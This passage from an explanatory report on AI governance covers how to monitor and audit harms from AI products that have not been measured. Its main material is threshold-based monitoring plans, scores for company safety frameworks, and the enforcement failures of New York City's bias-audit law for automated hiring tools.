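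The Stanford researchers have partial answers. They compared more- and less-exposed workers in the same firm at the same time, so anything that affected all of a firm's staff equally would cancel out. In the 2025 version, the pattern also remained when they left out technology firms and jobs that people can do remotely. The gap has widened steadily since they first reported it, which is hard to attribute to a rise in interest rates several years ago. But these checks can't rule out a change that hit junior desk jobs harder than other jobs in the same firm. AI is a plausible cause of at least part of the gap, but how much is uncertain.

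#### Why Canada's results look different

Statistics Canada was more sceptical, finding that young people may be having more trouble getting a job but that AI is not necessarily the reason (CityNews, *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring*, 2026). Youth hiring also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI, according to *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (Head Topics, November 2026).

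The studies cover different countries and different measures. The Canadian study is about hiring, while the 19% figure is about how many people have jobs. Suppose an employer has 100 workers aged 22 to 25. Each year about 25 of them turn 26 and another 15 leave, so the employer has to hire 40 to replace them. If it hires only 32, a study of hiring would show a 20% fall, but a study of employment would show a fall of only 8% in the number of young workers after a year. A hiring freeze of any kind would also affect this age group first, because young workers leave the group when they turn 26, while experienced workers stay in theirs.

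The two studies also emphasize different comparisons. If hiring fell by 20% in exposed jobs and by 18% in other jobs, a researcher who looked only at exposed jobs might blame AI for the whole 20%, while one who compared the two groups would attribute at most 2 percentage points to exposure. The Stanford study compared the two groups, so a general decline in youth hiring can't explain its result. AI may have affected young workers more in the United States than in Canada, or its effect in Canada may still be too small to detect.

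The payroll data is also incomplete, because the index that SIEPR describes follows only firms that used ADP's services throughout a five-year period. It would not include a graduate who joined a company founded in 2024, and new companies may well hire differently from established ones.

A monitoring plan that requires proof of cause before anyone acts will probably never lead to action. If economists with millions of payroll records can't establish cause, a chatbot company with two surveys and some user complaints won't either.

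### Monitoring that leads to action

A useful plan specifies in advance what the organisation will watch and what it will do. For the benefits tool, it might look like this:

| Part of the plan | What the office writes down before launch |
|---|---|
| Baseline | In the past year, staff suspended the payments of 150 of the 1,000 claimants they reviewed |
| Signs | Suspensions each month, counted separately for people with several jobs; a monthly check of 20 suspensions that nobody appealed; reports from two food banks |
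| Threshold | 19 or more suspensions a month for two months in a row, or at least ten wrong suspensions in one check of 20 |
| Person responsible | The head of claimant services, who can switch the ranking off |
| Deadline | Ten working days after either threshold is crossed |
| If nobody decides in time | Staff go back to choosing files at random |

The office has to record the baseline before launch because it cannot recover some of the data later. Its files show past suspensions, but the food banks may not have recorded how many people told them last year that they were afraid to claim. Choosing the signs beforehand also prevents managers from looking through 30 statistics afterwards and reporting only the five that improved.

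#### Setting the threshold

A threshold should be high enough to avoid constant false alarms. If the tool changes nothing, the office can expect 12 or 13 suspensions a month, and chance alone will produce 19 or more in about 4% of months. That sounds rare, but over a year the chance of at least one such month is

1 − 0.96¹² ≈ 39%.

Waiting for two such months in a row reduces the chance of a false alarm to less than 2% a year. If the tool doubled the rate of suspensions, the office would still have almost a nine in ten chance of noticing within two months. But the office probably wouldn't detect a rise from 15% to 18% this way, so it should also check the yearly total, where the difference between 150 and 180 suspensions would be fairly clear.

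How strong the evidence should be depends on what the office will do in response. Suppose its managers think that using a harmful ranking for one month is at least as bad as needlessly going without the ranking for ten. They should then switch it off whenever the chance that it is harmful exceeds 1 in 11 (about 9%). Withdrawing it permanently would be a greater loss and should require stronger evidence. Separating the two decisions makes it easier to act early, because the person responsible can switch the ranking off without declaring the whole project a failure.

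An organisation can also launch a product in a way that makes it easier to tell whether the product caused a harm. If the benefits office has eight branches, it could draw lots to decide which two start using the tool each quarter. For most of the year, it could compare branches that have the tool with similar ones that do not. A recession would affect both groups, so it would be less likely to be mistaken for an effect of the tool. This takes little extra effort if the office is planning a staged release anyway, but the comparison ends when the last branches start using the tool.

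#### Who can switch it off

The GPAI Code requires companies to define who is responsible for each risk. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) concentrates on this rule because it needs the most clarification. The Code presumes that an arrangement is adequate if the executives who run activities such as research or product development own the risks, and a different executive, with no responsibility for those activities, supports and monitors the work.

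Even with an independent observer, the people with the clearest duty to manage a risk are also those whose products would suffer from a restriction. There is good reason to involve them, since a head of product knows which feature to change. A company can limit the conflict of interest by making restriction the default. For example, if the threshold for action is crossed and the head of product does nothing for ten days, the company turns the feature off, and she has to give her reasons in writing to turn it back on.

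### What monitoring cannot reach

Outsiders depend heavily on what companies choose to share. The EU's Digital Services Act lets approved researchers request data from the largest online platforms and search engines, but the AI Act gives them no similar right for AI systems in general. Under Article 77 of the AI Act, bodies that protect fundamental rights can obtain documents about high-risk systems and ask for tests of them. These powers would help with the benefits tool but probably not with the school chatbot.

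Companies have a fair reason to be careful about sharing conversations, because people tell chatbots things they would not tell a doctor. As a compromise, researchers can write the analysis and the company can run it, releasing only the totals. The company should agree beforehand that it can't block publication. Users can also donate copies of their own conversations, although those who do are unlikely to be typical.

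Some people affected by a product never appear in its data. When a pupil has the chatbot write her side of a quarrel with a friend, the company can see her messages but not the friend, who may have stopped trusting anything she writes. Only surveys of whole classes, including pupils who don't use the chatbot, would detect this. People who stop claiming benefits are also missing from the data, and the office can reach them only through others.

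Monitoring also can't undo a harm. The number of people harmed before an organisation stops is roughly the number harmed each month multiplied by the months that pass before it acts. If a system harms 50 people a month, the harm takes six months to become visible, analysts need two months to confirm it and managers take one month to decide, then

50 × (6 + 2 + 1) = 450 people

will have suffered harm. Faster managers could save at most 50 of them. For the trainee radiologists who get too little practice, the first delay could be ten years. Good monitoring is therefore a reason to release a product whose harms would appear quickly and could be put right, but a much weaker one when the harms are slow or permanent.

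### Is the public being used as test subjects?

Critics object that companies that release first and monitor later are experimenting on the public. In medical research, people have to agree to take part, an ethics committee reviews the plan, and participants can leave. Pupils whose school adopts a chatbot may get none of these protections, and their friends who receive messages it wrote get none.

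A Facebook experiment in 2012 drew similar complaints. For a week, the company changed the mix of cheerful and gloomy posts that 689,003 users saw, to find out whether this would affect the mood of their own posts. The effect was tiny, but many people were angry when they learned about the study in 2014, because Facebook had not asked the users for their specific consent.

Defenders of monitoring answer that releasing a chatbot and measuring nothing is often worse, because it exposes the same pupils to the same risks and nobody learns from it. People seem to judge experiments more harshly than untested decisions. In *Objecting to Experiments That Compare Two Unobjectionable Policies or Treatments* (2019), Meyer and colleagues ran 16 studies with 5,873 participants. People often accepted either of two policies when an institution imposed it on everyone, but disapproved when the institution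 assigned the two at random to find out which worked better.

This is a good defence of monitoring, but monitoring does not justify releasing a product that is too dangerous to give to people without their consent. The monitoring is itself wrong if the company analyses private conversations without telling anyone.

The philosopher Ibo van de Poel takes a middle position in *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology* (2016). He accepts that introducing a new technology is a kind of experiment on society. Since no company could get the consent of everyone it might affect, he proposes 16 conditions for a responsible experiment. Among other things, there should be no other reasonable way to gain the knowledge, and those in charge should contain the risks, be willing to stop, and either exclude vulnerable people or give them extra protection.

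Conditions like these would rule out waiting for the public to discover harms that a company could easily have tested for before release, such as a chatbot's tendency to flatter users. They would allow the school chatbot only if the company could meet them in practice. It could tell pupils and parents what it is watching for, let pupils refuse without losing access to homework help, and have someone outside the company review the plan. The benefits office would find this harder, because a claimant who refuses to let software rank her still needs the money. It could let her choose an ordinary review instead, as long as staff did not treat the choice as a sign of fraud.

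## Checking whether the work was done

A year after the school chatbot's launch, an auditor opens the company's risk register and finds 40 harms marked "unmeasured", each with an owner and a review date. If the company had measured these harms, she could repeat its tests and compare the results. Instead, she has to read the records and question the people who wrote them to find out whether anyone managed the harms or only listed them. A regulator or board member would have the same difficulty.

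### What companies promise

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scores the safety frameworks of twelve AI companies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and who oversees the process. Scores run from 0%, for a criterion the framework never mentions, to 100%, and firm commitments score higher than phrases such as "may consider".

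Anthropic scored highest with 34%, just ahead of OpenAI with 33%, and Cohere scored lowest with 8%. The median was 18%. Low scores were likely, because Stelling and colleagues chose a standard that older industries took decades to reach. But they calculated that a company would score 54%, three times the median, if it matched the best commitment any company has already made on each criterion.

The companies did especially badly on commitments to look for previously unknown kinds of risk, with all twelve scoring 10% or less. Amazon, G42 and NVIDIA hinted that their testing might reveal new risks, but the other nine did not.

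Most companies also failed to explain why they had left out particular risks. Cohere did explain that it excluded radiological and nuclear risks and AI that copies itself because research on their likelihood was still immature. An auditor should welcome the explanation but question the reasoning, since weak evidence about a risk doesn't show that the risk is small.

These scores are for written promises about catastrophic risks, so a high score would be weak evidence of how a company handles loneliness or bias. Companies may also do more or less than they promise. xAI released Grok 4 without a model card (a document describing a model and its test results), although it had promised in its framework to share evaluation results. The researchers worked at SaferAI, which had helped G42 write the third-ranked framework.

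The scores don't cover some newer documents. The study scored Anthropic's policy of May 2025, but Anthropic added a separate compliance framework in December 2025 and released version 3 of its main policy in February 2026. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, which covers manipulation, also came out in 2026.

A newer framework can be weaker than the one it replaces. xAI's draft framework contained specific capability thresholds, which the company removed from the final version in August 2025. Stelling and colleagues found that several companies had weakened commitments without a clear justification. When a company doesn't publish a log of its changes and the reasons for them, outsiders can't tell whether it made a sensible correction or backed away from a commitment. Auditors should keep the old versions and compare them with the new ones themselves.

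### What developers report about social effects

In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) scored 186 reports that developers published when releasing models, and 248 later sources, mostly by outsiders. They scored each on seven subjects: bias, sensitive content, unequal performance across groups, environmental impact, privacy, financial costs, and the working conditions of people who label data and moderate content. A source scored 0 on a subject if it reported nothing and 3 if it gave enough detail for readers to make sense of the result.

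Developers averaged 0.77 and outsiders 2.64. Part of that difference probably comes from the method. The researchers searched for outside papers on each subject, so those papers nearly always covered it, whereas a developer that reported nothing on a subject scored zero. Outsiders also can't supply all the missing information. Only the developer knows how much electricity it used or what it paid its moderators, and just 15 of the 186 reports mentioned labour conditions.

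The averages for a few quarters show how reporting at release has changed.

| Quarter of release | Models | Bias | Environmental costs | All seven subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–September 2022 | 4 | 1.50 | 2.25 | 1.25 |
| July–September 2023 | 12 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| July–September 2024 | 22 | 0.23 | 0.73 | 0.44 |
| April–June 2025 | 22 | 0.32 | 0.27 | 0.28 |
| July–September 2025 | 11 | 1.09 | 0.18 | 0.66 |

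The decline in environmental reporting is fairly clear. Reporting on bias also fell, but it recovered in the last quarter, and with only 11 models it is too early to know whether the recovery will last.

Reuel and colleagues also interviewed ten people from organisations that develop models. One said bias gets some attention but, in the current political climate, "it's something we downplay". Another said companies leave out environmental figures because they don't want to look bad. For privacy and labour conditions, the researchers think the lack of reliable methods is a real obstacle.

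If a company published its emissions in 2022 and now says it can't measure them, an auditor can use this history to ask what has changed. The study is harder to use for the harms that worry the school counsellor, because Reuel and colleagues excluded effects on society, such as lost trust or growing inequality.

### New York City's law on hiring tools

Local Law 144 took effect in July 2023. Mayuga (2025), then head of the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, told the city council that the law bars employers from using an automated hiring tool unless it has had a bias audit in the past year. The employer must hire an independent auditor, publish a summary of the results and notify applicants.

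The main measure in Local Law 144 is the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. If a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.45 / 0.50 = 0.9. American regulators often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign of discrimination. The law requires employers to publish the ratio but sets no minimum.

#### Few audits, and no way to count the missing ones

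In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers, as a job applicant might. The students found 18 audits and 13 notices to applicants.

The study can't show whether the roughly 95% of employers with no public audit broke the law. The law covers a tool only if it replaces human judgement or outweighs the other factors in a decision, and each employer decides whether its own tool qualifies. An employer with no public audit may have no such tool, may have decided that its tool doesn't count, or may be hiding a bad result. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", because an outsider can't tell whether the employer has complied. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

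There is good reason to suspect that some employers hid bad results. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the published audits were below 0.8, yet several auditors said they had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. Publishing a low ratio could help a rejected applicant win a lawsuit, which might cost the employer far more than the fine for not publishing.

#### What the comptroller found

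The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, examined the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it ineffective. The department relied mainly on complaints, and Hoodline (2026), a local news site, reports that the department received two. The comptroller's staff called the city's hotline with test complaints, and 75% of these calls never reached the department, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

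The department had also reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the comptroller found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. According to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, the 32 names came from lists by Cornell University and the American Civil Liberties Union of employers that had published audits. The review could therefore include employers that had published flawed audits but not those that had published none.

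The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations, but so few complaints were getting through that it would have had little evidence either way. It accepted 10 of the comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. Timko and Schmidt, whose firm sells these audits, report that the department declined to study why there were so few complaints or to set up a process for finding violations that didn't rely on complaints.

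Enforcement may get tougher. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) describes a new commissioner with a record of aggressive enforcement, a larger budget and a new research division, and advises companies to list their automated hiring tools. But the city has been slow to act on past audits. McDonough's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026) reports that the city had only partly carried out the comptroller's 2023 recommendations on its own use of AI.

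#### What one required number leaves out

The law requires impact ratios for sex and for race or ethnicity, but not for disability, age or pregnancy.

Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply for jobs, and 100 people in each group are disabled. A tool rejects every disabled applicant and selects half of the others. It selects 450 men and 450 women, so the impact ratio is a perfect 1 despite the discrimination against disabled applicants. The employer could publish that result and comply with the law.

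In principle, an auditor could add the missing groups voluntarily. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, studied 116 published audits and found that nearly all of them covered only the categories the law requires. Yet some companies made much broader claims. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features were free of "any biases". An audit can therefore make a harm that the required number doesn't cover more of a problem than before, because applicants and managers may now believe that someone has checked for it.

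The number can be misleading even for the groups it covers. In 83% of the audits, the employer didn't know the sex or race of some applicants. Suppose the tool with a ratio of 0.9 for women also screened 30 applicants who did not state their sex. If all 30 were women it rejected, its selection rate for women would be 45 / 130, or about 35%, and the ratio would fall to 0.69. If all 30 were women it selected, the ratio would be 1.15. Gerchick and colleagues did this calculation for audits that disclosed how many applicants had missing data, and found that 70% of the ratios could be below 0.8 in the worst case. Under the milder assumption that applicants with missing data resembled the others, the share was 28%.

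Publishing the ratios still did some good, because more than half of the 116 audits contained at least one below 0.8, which the public would probably not have learned otherwise. The city could also require each employer to list, next to the ratio, the groups and harms that the audit did not examine. A separate city measure, whose text is on intro.nyc, requires a broader study of how such tools affect hiring and daily work among the city's own staff, including what employees say about them.

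### Five checks

An auditor who wants to know whether a company managed its unmeasured harms could start with these checks.

| Check | Evidence that would satisfy it | What would not be enough |
|---|---|---|
| Someone recorded the harm before the decision | An old version of the entry from a system that logs every change, or a copy that an outsider received at the time | A current document with an old date typed at the top |
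| The entry explains why nobody measured the harm | The metrics that staff considered, why they rejected each one, and the price if the reason was money | "Difficult to quantify" |
| The record includes dissent | The objection in the objector's own words, the reply, and the name of the person who decided | "We consulted a range of stakeholders" |
| The work changed a decision | Two versions of a plan, contract or feature, and a note linking the change to the harm | Minutes showing that a committee discussed the harm |
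| Someone used a trigger | The reading that crossed the threshold, its date, and what the owner did next | A page of charts that nobody has to act on |

Gerchick and colleagues noticed that some employers and auditors posted each new audit at the same web address as the last one, which erased the old one. In 86% of the audits, they couldn't find the date when the employer first used the tool, so a reader could not tell whether the audit came before that date. They recommend that employers send every audit to the enforcement agency, which would keep them all in one public place.

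An auditor can test a company's reason for not measuring something by checking whether competitors measure it. If two other chatbot companies already survey pupils about their friendships, the company should write "we chose not to measure this" instead of "we cannot measure this". To check whether dissent was recorded fairly, the auditor can phone the school counsellor who disagreed and ask whether the entry is fair to what he said. Amsterdam's register entry for Smart Check was one-sided, so an auditor who relied on it would not have known whom to call.

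A company could satisfy the fourth check with a trivial change, such as rewording a notice to parents. A change that required a sacrifice, such as delaying a launch by a month or leaving out a popular feature, is much better evidence that someone took the harm seriously. No single product has to pass this check, because sometimes the original plan was fine. But if a company has released ten products and can't name one decision that its register changed, the register probably has no influence.

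The fifth check raises an obvious problem, since a trigger may go unused because nothing went wrong. The auditor can judge this better across the whole register than for one entry. Suppose that each of the 40 entries has a trigger that chance alone would set off in 5% of years, and that the triggers are independent. The chance that none of them goes off in two years is

0.95⁸⁰ ≈ 1.7%.

If the log is empty after two years, either the company set its thresholds very high or nobody has been taking the readings. She can also run a drill, as the comptroller's staff did when they called the hotline. With one senior manager's agreement, she could give the company an invented reading that crosses a threshold and see whether it reaches the owner and how long he takes to respond.

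### Paperwork or a record

Critics argue that process duties mostly produce paperwork. If each of the 40 entries takes one working day a year to maintain, the register takes up about two months that someone could have spent talking to pupils. Large companies can hire people to write convincing entries, but small ones may struggle. Reuel and colleagues favour more disclosure but warn that it could encourage superficial compliance and burden smaller developers more heavily.

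Audits in New York are good evidence for the critics. Some of those that Gerchick and colleagues read tested the tool on fake applicants with randomly generated scores. Such an audit takes time and money but doesn't show how the tool treats real people.

The usual alternative is to judge companies by results and make them pay for the harm they cause. This works well when people can measure the harm and trace it to a product, as with a wrong drug dose. But a court can't judge results that nobody can measure. If nobody can show that pupils lost friends because of a chatbot, a court looking only at results couldn't distinguish a company that ignored the counsellor's warning from one that spent a year acting on it. The court would need a record of what each company knew and did.

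The record is useful only if someone reads it and has the power to act. The comptroller could contradict the city because 32 companies had published audits and researchers had kept track of them. The law fell short mainly because it let employers decide whether it applied to them and relied on complaints for enforcement. A legislature could avoid these design faults by requiring employers to register every hiring tool and having the agency check a random sample each year.

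A harder problem is that a record can be used against whoever writes it. California can fine a large AI developer up to $1 million for violating the safety framework the developer wrote. The fine gives companies some reason to keep their promises, but also a reason to promise little, since nobody can prove that a company broke a commitment to act "as appropriate". Employers in New York have a similar reason not to disclose a low impact ratio.

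Reuel and colleagues suggest legal protection for companies that report in good faith. If the protection were too broad, a company could escape the consequences of discrimination by reporting it. A narrower rule could stop regulators from penalising a company just for recording a concern, while leaving it fully liable for how it responded. Regulators could also set a minimum content for each entry, including a named owner and a trigger, so that a company gains nothing by being vague.

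A company that passes all five checks may still have released a harmful chatbot, because the checks cover what people did about a harm, not how large it was. But they make it harder for the head of youth safety to say later that nobody warned her, or for her employer to say that no particular person was responsible for the decision.
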